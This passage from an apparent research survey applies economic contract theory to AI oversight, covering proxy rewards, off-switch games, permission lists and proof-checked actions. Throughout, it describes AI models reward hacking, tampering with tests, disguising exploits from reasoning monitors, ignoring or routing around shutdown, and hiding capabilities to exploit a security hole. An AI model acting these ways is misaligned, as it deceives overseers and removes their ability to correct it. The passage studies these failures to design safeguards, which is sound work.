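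The theorem describes the end state of optimisation but not how quickly the system reaches it. In the recommender example, stopping midway would have been ideal, but the proxy doesn't show when to stop. A designer can limit the loss by setting a minimum level for a feature the proxy leaves out, much as backups limit how much data an AI can destroy.

### The two remedies and their assumptions

One remedy is to make the AI keep every left-out feature at its current level. If the proxy also values the included features correctly at those levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But the AI has to avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede is hard. The remedy can also be too restrictive. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of attention, so keeping each at 7 leaves no room for improvement.

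The other remedy is to let the human revise the proxy, or switch the AI off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself. Before the first revision, the AI could sacrifice a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so the human's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add several assumptions:

- The AI is efficient, which means it takes from the left-out features only what it needs to raise the proxy.
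- The human can see the current state and puts into the proxy the *J* features that add the most utility per unit of resources.
- The AI changes the world slowly compared with how often the human intervenes, and doesn't obstruct the revisions.

True utility then rises until the top *J* + 1 features each add the same amount per unit. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the right features to reward at the start. The designers' mistake was to keep rewarding them after all four features had reached 5. The guarantee would end early if the AI took only from diversity, with well-being still at 7, the other three features at about 4.1 and utility at about 19.4.

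Using both remedies achieves the full 20, but it requires the assumptions behind each. The efficiency assumption seems the hardest to accept for unmodelled actions, because it rules out an AI that wipes a database to save itself a little work.

### Why a weaker reward can be safer

Economists had studied a similar problem in human jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and the two kinds of teaching compete for the same hours. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best reward for each extra unit of effort on basic skills is

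*B*₁ − *d* · *B*₂,

where *B*₁ is the value of that unit, *B*₂ is the value of a unit of effort on the untested skills, and *d* is how much untested effort it displaces. If *B*₁ is 10, *B*₂ is 8 and *d* is 0.5, the best reward is 6, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

Sometimes it is best not to reward the measured outcome at all. Suppose a builder will work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and care. The homeowner can measure speed but not care, and a job done without care is worthless. Any bonus for speed would lead the builder to put all the hours into speed, so Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a fixed wage is best.

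Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise conclude that a weaker reward on an AI's measurable task can be better. Their argument depends on the agent doing some of the unmeasured work without being rewarded for it. Many people do this, and an AI may too because of its earlier training. If the AI doesn't tend to, weakening the reward helps little.

This advice conflicts with the scaled-reward bound, since a reward large enough to outweigh private benefits can also make it worthwhile to exploit the measure. Suppose that inflating the measure by 10 takes effort equivalent to a loss of 6 for the AI. With a reward weight of 0.5, the AI gains only 5 from doing so, but with a weight of 1 it gains 10, which makes the effort worthwhile. A stronger reward therefore deters theft but can encourage gaming, so the best strength depends on which the developer fears more. An exploit that takes no effort is worthwhile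 at any positive reward, so weakening the reward can make gaming less likely without improving the worst case.

Capping the reward has a similar effect. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* proves that a cap limits how far a language model can move from its original behaviour when the procedure also penalises such movement. In its experiments, the cap reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a measure. A developer has probably checked the measure more thoroughly on behaviour close to the original, so limiting the movement gives some protection against flaws the developer missed.

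Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating tasks that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure, and giving strong rewards only for the first kind. A developer could strongly reward one AI for writing code and have a second AI, which has no stake in the results, maintain the tests. The first AI must have no way to alter the tests or influence the second AI.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI and argue that measurement gets harder as an AI gains tools. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 things to check and 100 tools create 5,050. If a team added five checks per tool, its coverage would fall from 91% to 10%. This may overstate the problem, since one test of the finished product can cover many interactions.

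Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting where an AI will put too much effort. It divides the weight the AI acts on by the weight the principal would want. Contrary to their claim, a measured feature with an index above 1 doesn't always get too much effort. If three equally valuable features have indices of 2, 1.1 and 0.5, and quality grows with the square root of effort, the second gets 22% of the effort, although it should get a third. The index is more reliable at the extremes. If effort is equally productive for every feature, the one with the highest index gets too much and the one with the lowest gets too little.

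### Whether markets restrain the AI

An AI that pursues a proxy wastes its owner's resources, so competition might limit the problem. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose AI agents divide computing capacity between useful work and a task that only raises a proxy score. Each AI values both its firm's profit and the score.

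Prices limit how much capacity these AIs divert. When they divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, so the AIs have more reason to do it.

Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the risk of a disaster that hits all firms. The prospect of disaster lowers expected profits but not the proxy score, which makes diversion more attractive. The same economy can then settle in very different states. In an example where the disaster destroys 99% of output, AIs might divert about 3% of capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect other AIs to do. (A third equilibrium, at 35%, is unstable.)

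Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to estimate realistic values. The central estimates imply a single outcome, with 1% to 7% of capacity diverted and a disaster probability of 0.1% to 1.3%. These estimates are guesses, and Pinter notes that the low diversion is largely an input. Two of the more adverse scenarios the language models supplied imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

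In this model, spending more on verification doesn't always help. When all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit. Shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification works better because it lowers the risk of disaster without reducing useful output.

Market discipline is a weak substitute for a good measure because it works only if the AI cares about the firm's profit and has to give up useful capacity to raise the score. Rewriting a test file takes almost no capacity, so prices would do little to discourage it.

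### How often models exploit a measure

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that models exploit flawed measures, but how often they do so varies greatly with the set-up. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 54% of one set of tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

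*SWE-Marathon* (2026) used very long software tasks that models could in principle do honestly. Models attempted an exploit in 13.8% of 1,300 runs and handed in work containing one in 10.2%.

These percentages measure different things, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling them. It reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited a benchmark 0.6% of the time, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. This suggests that training on rewards can encourage the behaviour, but the evidence comes from only one family of models.

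A model can also satisfy a measure without achieving the real outcome, even if it doesn't tamper with the measure. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked coding agents to build a software library. Agents that could use the tests while working passed them with a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. Agents without the tests built too little of the library. A developer who looked only at the score would have preferred the agents that had the tests.

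Telling models not to cheat helps somewhat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that instructions to obey the rules reduced but did not eliminate cheating in five models, and that most models cheated more as tasks got harder. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), which trained four smaller models, prohibitions delayed and reduced reward hacking. But these models' written reasoning often disguised the exploits, sometimes as efforts to prevent cheating, so a monitor that read only the reasoning could miss them.

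In one comparison, a stronger grader wrongly credited a smaller share of points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on scores from an AI grader and checked the scores with a stronger panel. On medical questions with a weak grader, about 39% of newly credited points were wrong at first, and the share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

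Developers can also search for exploits before the AI does. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) had one model repeatedly attack and repair the checks. The repaired checks reduced exploitation by stronger models that had played no part in the process, including Claude Opus 5, and legitimate work mostly still passed. This is encouraging because a developer may have to protect a measure against an AI more capable than any available tester. However, the reduction was shown only across today's gap in ability, and a much stronger model might still find exploits.

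*SWE-Marathon* combined checks on the tasks beforehand, restrictions while the AI worked and, for some tasks, an AI reviewer afterwards. None of the 132 exploits that models submitted earned a reward. But that count includes only exploits the auditors recognised, so an exploit that fooled both the checks and the auditors would look like honest success.

Another approach changes what the model learns from a flawed measure. *Countdown-Code* (2026) added a line to the training prompts that pointed to the loophole, then removed that line for testing. Two small models exploited the loophole almost every time in training and almost never afterwards. This did not fix the measure, so the training scores were still a poor guide to whether the models could do the task.

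### Questions for an assessor

1. What is the largest amount by which any action could raise the measure above the real value, and what prevents a larger error? If nobody can give a figure, the guarantee covers only the measured payoff.
2. Has anyone compared the measure with the real outcome for behaviour very different from the AI's usual behaviour?
3. Can the AI read or change anything that produces the score, such as test files, timers, logs or the grader's instructions?
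4. What does the principal value that the measure leaves out, and how far could it fall before someone noticed?
5. What would the AI have to give up to exploit the measure? If the answer is nothing, a weaker reward will not protect the principal.
6. If the developer reports a rate of exploitation, what counted as an exploit, who decided, how many independent runs were there, and could the AI see the tests? Did the behaviour persist after the developer closed the loophole?
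7. Who checks the measure again when the AI gets a new tool?
8. Does the developer keep a second measure that never affects the reward, and how large a gap between the two would stop training or deployment?

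## Leave unforeseen decisions to the human

The guarantees so far all need a number that holds even for actions nobody has listed, such as a limit on the damage an action can do or on how far it can inflate a measure. A designer who can't supply such a number could instead write rules for the cases people can foresee and let a human decide the rest. Economists study this arrangement as an incomplete contract, which, like most real contracts, doesn't specify what should happen in every circumstance.

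### Who decides when the contract is silent

If a lease says nothing about solar panels, the landlord usually decides whether the tenant may install them. Economists use the term "residual right of control" for the authority to decide whatever a contract leaves open.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this idea to AI. They start from a 1980s result about who should make decisions that a contract leaves out, which says that joint profit is highest when control goes to the party whose decisions affect it most. This could favour a capable AI, since its decisions may well matter most. But handing control to the AI is safe only if it has the human's true utility function, and nobody knows how to write that down. The case for human control therefore rests on the risk that the AI has the wrong goal, and it holds even if the AI would decide more skilfully.

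People fill many gaps in contracts without asking anyone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human worker, each told to carry boxes across a room with no mention of vases. When a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over. The worker walks around it, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract and the worker expects to face consequences for breaking them. A general instruction to disturb as little as possible wouldn't replace these terms, because nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can consult such outside norms.

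The right to decide is also of little use to someone who can't exercise it. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to implement one's choice, from real authority, the capacity to do so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model in which a principal who has both the right to intervene and the information to do it well discourages the agent from learning about its surroundings, because the agent expects the principal to overrule it. An AI's reports to its overseers may likewise depend on what it expects them to do with the information.

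They also suggest that an AI's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign of alignment, since a misaligned AI loses more when humans intervene. But an AI could easily game a count of its requests by asking often about harmless matters and never about the ones on which it disagrees with people.

### Contracts written in terms of payoffs

The parties may not need to describe future actions. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue that if people can forecast the probabilities of their possible payoffs, they can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. For example, a buyer might know that one good will be worth 50 next year and all others nothing, without being able to describe the right one yet. The contract lets the seller describe a good then, and the buyer either accepts it and pays 50 or rejects it and pays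 nothing, so the seller has a reason to offer the right one.

In the general version, once both parties know the situation, one of them must list every feasible action and propose a procedure for choosing among them. The other can challenge the list by naming a feasible action it omits. A successful challenger gets to choose the outcome, which gives the first party a reason to leave nothing out. Under certain conditions, the parties do as well as if they could have described every action in advance.

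Two of these conditions are hard to meet in AI oversight. Both parties must learn the full situation before they carry out the contract, and a court must be able to check whether an action is feasible. In the earlier server example, the company had never heard of the medium server, so it could not have challenged a list that left that server out.

Maskin and Tirole point out that the standard principal-agent model fails a further condition. Their mechanism gets people to reveal facts that affect what they want now. Evidence of how hard the agent worked doesn't affect what anyone wants once the work is over, so the contract has to describe it in advance. Suppose a product comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red otherwise. A contract that mentions colour can reward effort exactly. If nobody foresaw the colours, pay has to depend on quality, which is partly luck. The theorem may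 therefore help with choices a human and an AI make together in the open, but it offers little protection against actions the AI takes unobserved.

The main reply from economists concerns renegotiation. Oliver Hart and John Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) presents a model meant to put the theory of incomplete contracts on a rigorous footing. Maskin's *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002) explains that the contract must fine the challenger to deter false challenges, and that the fine must go to an outsider, or the other party would profit from making valid challenges fail. But just before the challenger pays, both parties would rather renegotiate and split the money between themselves. In Hart and Moore's model, such mechanisms end up no better than having no contract.

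Maskin answers that a random fine avoids the problem if the parties dislike risk. The challenger has an equal chance of paying the other party a large sum or receiving the same sum from it, which hurts the challenger but gives the other party nothing on average. Maskin concedes, however, that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs. This matters more for AI than the dispute about fines, because a developer would have to know how likely an action nobody has thought of is to cost 300.

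In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012), Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues found another weakness in mechanisms of this kind. In their example, a good is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer, who announces its value and pays that amount. If the buyer says 10, the seller can challenge. The buyer then pays a fine of 9 and may buy the good for 6, an offer designed so that only a buyer who had lied would accept. The seller collects 15 if the buyer accepts but pays a fine of 9 if the buyer refuses. When both buyer and seller know the value, the buyer tells the truth.

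Now suppose that each has a tiny chance of misjudging the value, and that the buyer has better information than the seller. If a seller who expects honesty thinks the good is worth 14 and hears the buyer say 10, the seller concludes that the buyer must have seen evidence of a low value, and doesn't challenge. The buyer can then lie safely, so the seller can't keep expecting honesty. An AI that knows more than its overseer is in the buyer's position and could get away with a false report because the overseer has learned to trust its judgement.

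### The off-switch game

All these mechanisms assume that the two parties want different things. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models an AI that wants to maximise the human's payoff but is unsure what that payoff is. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

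Suppose the AI thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while the human knows which value is correct.

| AI's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

*The human's payoff, which is also the AI's.*

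Waiting is better than acting by an average of 4, because the human prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good. The AI keeps its off switch because the human's decision is evidence about whether the action is good.

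Human error weakens this incentive. With these payoffs, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e* and the AI thinks the action is good with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e* and acting is worth 20*p* − 10. An AI that thinks the action is probably good waits only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the chance it gives to being wrong itself. The human's error rate must be below 40% if the AI is 60% confident, and below 5% if it is 95% confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, because an AI that is too unsure of what people want is too inefficient to be useful.

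### Adding an action to the off-switch game

Under a contract, an extra action can't lower the agent's best payoff but may lower the principal's. In the off-switch game the two payoffs are the same, so neither can fall:

1. Before the addition, the AI's best choice is to wait, which gives the human 6 on average.
2. After the addition, waiting is still possible and still gives 6.
3. The AI therefore switches only to an action that gives the human more than 6.

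If the AI gains an action worth −30 and values it correctly, it keeps waiting. The argument holds for any number of new actions and any amount of possible damage, even if the human has never heard of the actions. No contract discussed so far protects the principal this well. But the argument protects the human's average payoff, not the human's ability to switch the AI off. If the AI gains an action that is truly worth 7 and needs no approval, it will take it without asking, and the human will be better off by 1.

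Now suppose the new action disables the approval step, and the AI estimates its value at 7 when it is really −30. Since 7 is more than the 6 from waiting, the AI stops waiting, and the human's payoff falls from 6 to −30. The AI's objective is still to maximise the human's payoff, and it correctly chooses the option it rates highest, but its rating is wrong. The AI's immunity to added actions therefore assumes that it evaluates new actions correctly, including those its designers never considered.

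The damage depends on the size of the error. Let *M* be the most by which the AI overestimates any action, and suppose it values waiting correctly. Any action it prefers to waiting has an estimated value of at least 6, so its true value is at least 6 − *M*. In the example *M* is 37, so the human is guaranteed only −31. The AI's estimate now has the same role as the proxy in the previous section, and the designer needs a limit on its error for the same reason.

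More actions give the AI more chances to make such an error. Suppose 100 unlisted actions are all harmful, and the AI has an independent 1% chance of rating each one above 6. The chance that it overrates at least one is about 63%, and if it does, it will take the one it overrates most. An AI that values nearly every action correctly may therefore still make a harmful choice.

An overestimate doesn't always do harm, because the AI may be able to propose the new action and wait. Suppose the AI estimates the action's value at 7 because it thinks the action is 85% likely to be worth +10 and 15% likely to be worth −10. It values proposing the action at 8.5, since it expects the human to block the action if it is bad, so it proposes the action instead of taking it. The human sees that the action is really worth −30 and refuses, which leaves the human with 0. The AI's doubt about whether the action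 is good can thus protect the human even when its estimate is badly wrong. This protection disappears if the AI is certain that the action is good, thinks the human errs more than 15% of the time, or can't propose the action before taking it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI that is overconfident in its evaluations will be hard to correct, but one designed to doubt everything would be of little use. They also found that when the AI has more actions to choose from, a given incentive to wait for the human comes with a larger loss of value. Experience may not correct the AI's estimates. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, considers a robot that learns what a person wants from the person's orders. If the robot's model of the person leaves out something the person cares about, the robot will have some chance of choosing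 badly however long it learns.

### When the error is in the AI's own model

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines how useful an off switch is if the designers have made a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the off-switch game. In the main example, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the AI values the risky action at 2 or 54. A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs any gains because no outcome is worth more than 2.

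Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI is sure that the risky action is better than shutting down and so ignores the order. Programming the AI to obey every shutdown order solves this, because the human can then tell it to take the safe action and shut down afterwards. A working AI takes the safe action and produces a value of 1, while a faulty one starts the risky action and then stops, producing 0, so the average is 0.9.

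Carey then adds one action, a route that avoids the point where the human can order a shutdown. The faulty AI takes this route, and the human again expects to lose. A safeguard that looked sound therefore fails the added-action test in this new setting.

Carey tries two repairs. The first gives the AI a large reward for shutting down, but this makes a working AI shut down too, so the human gets nothing. The second gives the AI as much reward for shutting down as it would expect to get by carrying on. This succeeds if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce the AI's reward, but fails if avoiding it would bring a small gain, such as the chance to reuse the switch's hardware. A designer who can't list the AI's actions can't know which case applies.

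The AI may also have an incomplete list of its own actions. One published safeguard has the AI follow human orders for a trial period, then defer to the human from then on if its model predicted those orders poorly. Carey describes an AI that passes this check because its model treats two different actions as one. The AI sees the human choose this combined action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then always performs the worse of the two actions. If the better one was shutting down, the AI will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

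These examples depend on the AI giving no weight to the possibility of a programming error. Carey accepts that the original theorems apply if the AI's model is free of errors, which in practice would require the AI to be uncertain about everything that could matter. But reasoning about every possible world and set of values is far beyond any practical computation, so real systems will take shortcuts that may contain mistakes.

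Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. The AI should have no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the designers have misdescribed the AI's values or its available actions. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one. It would rely on far fewer correct assumptions than the off-switch game does. The incentive requirement is the difficult part, because it has to hold for ways of disabling the module that nobody has imagined.

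### When the human knows less than the AI

The off-switch game also assumes that the human can judge what the AI proposes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

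| Human's system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

*The shared payoff if the code runs.*

If the AI always waits, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old-style code at once and asks only about new-style code. So even a perfectly aligned AI working for a perfectly rational human will sometimes bypass the off switch.

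This doesn't lower the human's payoff, since the AI bypasses the switch only because doing so is worth more to both. But it makes the AI's behaviour hard to interpret. A developer who sees an AI skip an approval can't tell from that alone whether the AI had good private information or had overrated a harmful action.

Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows. But they also give examples in which giving the human more information, or giving the AI less, makes the AI defer less. If the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the human can make every decision without loss, but a limited channel can make the AI defer less than it would with no channel.

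These results assume that both players know the structure of the game, including which action the AI is proposing and what it might be worth. That assumption fails when the human has never heard of the action. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, acting at once is worth 2, but waiting is worth only 1 if the human can't tell good proposals from bad ones and approves half of them at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show more generally that if the human's decision is unrelated to the action's value, waiting is never better than both acting and switching off. An AI therefore has the least reason to wait when it has found an action that people don't understand, unless it can explain the action well enough for them to judge it.

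A human who refuses every proposal they can't assess will reject some good ones but won't approve any harmful ones, however highly the AI rates them. Refusing protects the human only if the AI can't go ahead without approval, and an AI that expects a refusal has a reason to look for a way around it.

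## Set permissions when the AI's capabilities are unknown

An AI's permissions determine whether it has to ask before it acts. Under a forbidden list, the AI may take any action that isn't listed without asking. An allowed list permits only the listed actions, so the AI has to ask before it tries anything new.

The choice matters most for actions nobody thought of, because a forbidden list allows them. In the running example, a bonus of 4.01 guaranteed the principal only 0.24 once the agent might have other actions. If the principal can confine the agent to working and idling, the designer's list of actions becomes complete and the guarantee returns to 95.99.

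### Why bans invite close substitutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the weakness of forbidden lists the "nearest unblocked strategy". If the designer bans the best way an AI has found to reach a goal, the AI moves on to the next best, which is often almost the same.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on an AI alignment wiki, describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to give them cocaine instead. They penalise every known drug, and it tries to invent a new one. Later it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After the last patch, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish and seems to behave well until it finds a way to alter people's brains directly, by which time the programmers can no longer edit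 it.

According to Arbital, this pattern should appear when an AI chooses actions for their consequences, nobody can check all the alternatives, and nobody has fully specified what people value. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess has too many positions to check this way, but a chess program doesn't need a list of bad positions because its designers can define checkmate exactly.

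Banning an action does not change the AI's goal. If the agent that maintains a company's software is trying to free up disk space but is not allowed to delete log files, it could empty them or set the system to keep logs for zero days, which would leave an auditor who needs the logs no better off. Similarly, when a profitable practice becomes illegal, businesses often switch to one that just satisfies the letter of the law.

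A commenter named Paul agrees with the reasoning but doubts that it will matter, because sensible developers won't build a system that maximises a fixed goal minus a list of exceptions. That may be right about goals, but people often write permissions this way, for example by blocking particular commands or websites. A ban seems more useful when it covers a step that every harmful route requires, such as sending data out of the company's network.

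### What an allowed list still has to get right

Arbital recommends that AIs choose only among strategies people have actively approved. This excludes unlisted actions, but an entry on the list can still be far too broad. The single entry "run a program" covers almost anything a computer can do.

Instructions raise the same problem. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) discusses a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any website, and whether there are unstated limits on what it may do. A list of allowed actions has to settle such questions in advance, in enough detail for someone to check the answers.

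Narrow permissions can still allow harm in combination. Suppose a company stores a file in three places and lets an AI delete any single copy. The first two deletions do no lasting damage, but the third destroys the file. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that developers can leave out obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, but can't be sure that thousands of harmless-looking steps are safe together. Osogami proposes limiting how many steps an AI may take before it consults a human. A limit of *T* steps would be acceptable once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 steps carries very low risk.

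The file example shows the weak point in this rule, because evidence that two deletions are harmless would lead a regulator to permit three. The evidence would also be hard to collect, since 20 allowed actions can form 3.2 million sequences of five steps and about 10 trillion of ten. Osogami presents the limit as a baseline for further research and leaves open how to make an AI stop at that limit. One suggestion in the paper is to write the limit into the AI's objective. A counter outside the AI that cuts off its tools seems safer, because it would work whatever the AI's objective.

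### A proof before every action

In October 2026, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposed a different kind of permission, which states conditions that must always hold and doesn't list actions at all. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to arrange a trip. The AI may commit at most €2,000 including fees, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It can plan the trip however it likes, but each action has to pass a check:

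1. The AI proposes an action and supplies a formal proof that the action keeps to the contract.
2. A program called the Airlock works out what the proof has to establish. It uses the contract, a model of what the action can do, and the information available to the AI.
3. The Airlock checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the AI receives an error message.

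The proof has to cover every outcome in the model, including what happens during the action, and it has to hold for every starting point consistent with what the AI can see. For a payment, the proof is arithmetic. An AI that has already committed €1,500 can prove that a further €450 stays within the budget, but no proof exists for €600. The AI's motives don't matter. If a malicious email persuades it to send the passport to a stranger, it can't supply the proof, because the stranger isn't the consulate.

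This prevents harmful sequences of actions, as long as the contract's conditions rule out the harm. Each action starts and ends in a situation that satisfies the conditions, so any sequence of them does too. If a file had three copies and the contract required at least one to survive, an AI could prove that the first two deletions were safe but not the third.

The Airlock also uses an extra rule to block actions that the model doesn't cover. Without this rule, an action with no outcomes in the model would pass, because the statement "every outcome keeps to the contract" would be true by default. The AI must therefore also prove that the model contains at least one outcome for the action.

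The designer now has to model the effects of actions instead of listing the actions. The model must include every state that an action can bring about, including errors, timeouts and half-finished transfers. It must also allow for changes that other people make in the meantime, such as a price rise or a cancelled booking. It may include outcomes that never happen, but then some harmless actions will be blocked. Leaving out a real outcome is more dangerous. If the AI commits €1,950 and the payment provider adds a 3% fee that nobody modelled, the family pays €2,008.50 even though every proof was correct. To look for such gaps, the designer can adapt the added-action test by adding an effect to a known action.

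The guarantee also requires the Airlock's records to stay accurate, so a record that a hotel room is booked needs some protection against the hotel cancelling. The contract's terms must also match what the parties meant. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match.

Finally, the AI must be able to act only through the Airlock. If it could also pay merchants directly, no model would restore the guarantee. A payment missing from the records would make them false. A recorded payment that took spending over the budget would make the model wrong, unless the model allowed for such payments. But if the model allowed for them during every action, no proof would be possible, and the AI could do nothing useful.

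Computer-checked proofs support the theorems, but the proposal includes no measurements of how often an AI could find the required proofs in time or what resources that would take. Its advice on assumptions is useful even without an Airlock. For each assumption, the parties record whether someone has proved it, who is responsible for it, what reduces the risk, and which risks they have accepted.

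### Abilities an AI can hide but not fake

A developer who knew what an AI could do and what it wanted could often give it more freedom than a rule written for every possible AI would allow. Bergemann and colleagues study how to find out an AI's type, meaning its feasible actions, preferences and information. An AI can pose as another type only if it can pass every test that the other type can pass.

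Their first result is a revelation principle. Whatever a developer can achieve with some combination of tests, interviews, trial periods and rewards, the developer can also achieve with a simpler mechanism. The AI reports its type, the mechanism recommends what to do, and the AI has nothing to gain by lying or disobeying. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any complicated scheme, and work out what each type of AI would say and do under it.
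2. Replace the scheme with a mechanism that asks for the AI's type and recommends exactly what that type would have done.
3. If an AI could gain by lying to the new mechanism, it could have made the same gain under the old scheme by copying the other type's test results. But it was already doing the best it could under the old scheme, so there is no such gain.

A designer therefore only needs to examine mechanisms of this simple kind. The result doesn't rule out other choices that are equally good for the AI and worse for the developer.

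Honesty and obedience have to be checked together. Suppose an AI might be able to exploit a security hole, and doing so would be worth 3 to it. If the AI shows this ability in a test, the developer monitors the hole, imposes a penalty of 10 for exploiting it, and rewards normal work with 2. If the AI fails the test, the developer rewards normal work with 1 and doesn't monitor the hole.

| What a capable AI does | Its payoff |
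|---|---|
| Shows the ability, then works | 2 |
| Shows the ability, then exploits the hole | −7 |
| Hides the ability, then works | 1 |
| Hides the ability, then exploits the hole | 3 |

A designer who checked only that an obedient AI does better by being honest, and that an honest AI does better by obeying, would approve the mechanism. The AI would then hide its ability and exploit the hole. Monitoring the hole whatever the test shows prevents this, and an AI that can't exploit the hole loses nothing. In their proofs, Bergemann and colleagues go further and forbid every action that the mechanism might not recommend after a given report, which amounts to a separate allowed list for each test result.

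Rewards can't always make an AI obey, even when they use up no resources. In the earlier server example, suppose the developer sees only which server the AI rents, and wants the small one for light jobs and the large one for heavy jobs. If the AI now values the large server over the small one by 3 on light jobs but only by 1 on heavy jobs, no reward works. The AI would need a bonus of at least 3 to choose the small server for light jobs, but any bonus above 1 would make it choose the small server for heavy jobs too. Bergemann and colleagues extend this comparison to any finite number of situations and types, and show that a linear program can check whether any rewards would support a given plan.

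### The best cap on a biased AI

In one example used to study sandbagging, a developer can only cap what the AI does. Suppose the AI decides how much to spend on each job. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The AI can see the right amount but always wants to spend 0.25 more, which is its bias. The developer's loss is the square of the gap between the amount spent and the right amount.

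An AI that can spend as much as it likes always overspends by 0.25, so the expected loss is 1/16. Under a cap, it overspends by 0.25 on cheaper jobs and spends exactly the cap on the rest. A slightly higher cap helps with jobs that need more than the cap and hurts on jobs that need less, so, as in Auster and Pavoni's model, the best cap equals the average right amount among the jobs where it binds. With a cap *ā* and a bias *b*, those are the jobs that need between *ā* − *b* and 1, so

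*ā* = (1 + *ā* − *b*)/2, which gives *ā* = 1 − *b*.

For a bias of 0.25 the best cap is 0.75. As long as the cap is at least as large as the bias, the expected loss is

*āb*² + (1 − *ā*)³/3 − 2*b*³/3,

which comes to 1/24. The cap therefore removes a third of the loss. (If the AI couldn't spend more than 1 in any case, the loss without a cap would be 5/96, and the cap would remove a fifth of it.)

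### When capability tests help

Now suppose the developer faces one of two AIs, each equally likely. The weaker one can spend up to 0.8 and the stronger one up to 1. The developer can test the AI before setting its cap, but the stronger AI can deliberately fail. The test's value depends on which AI is more biased.

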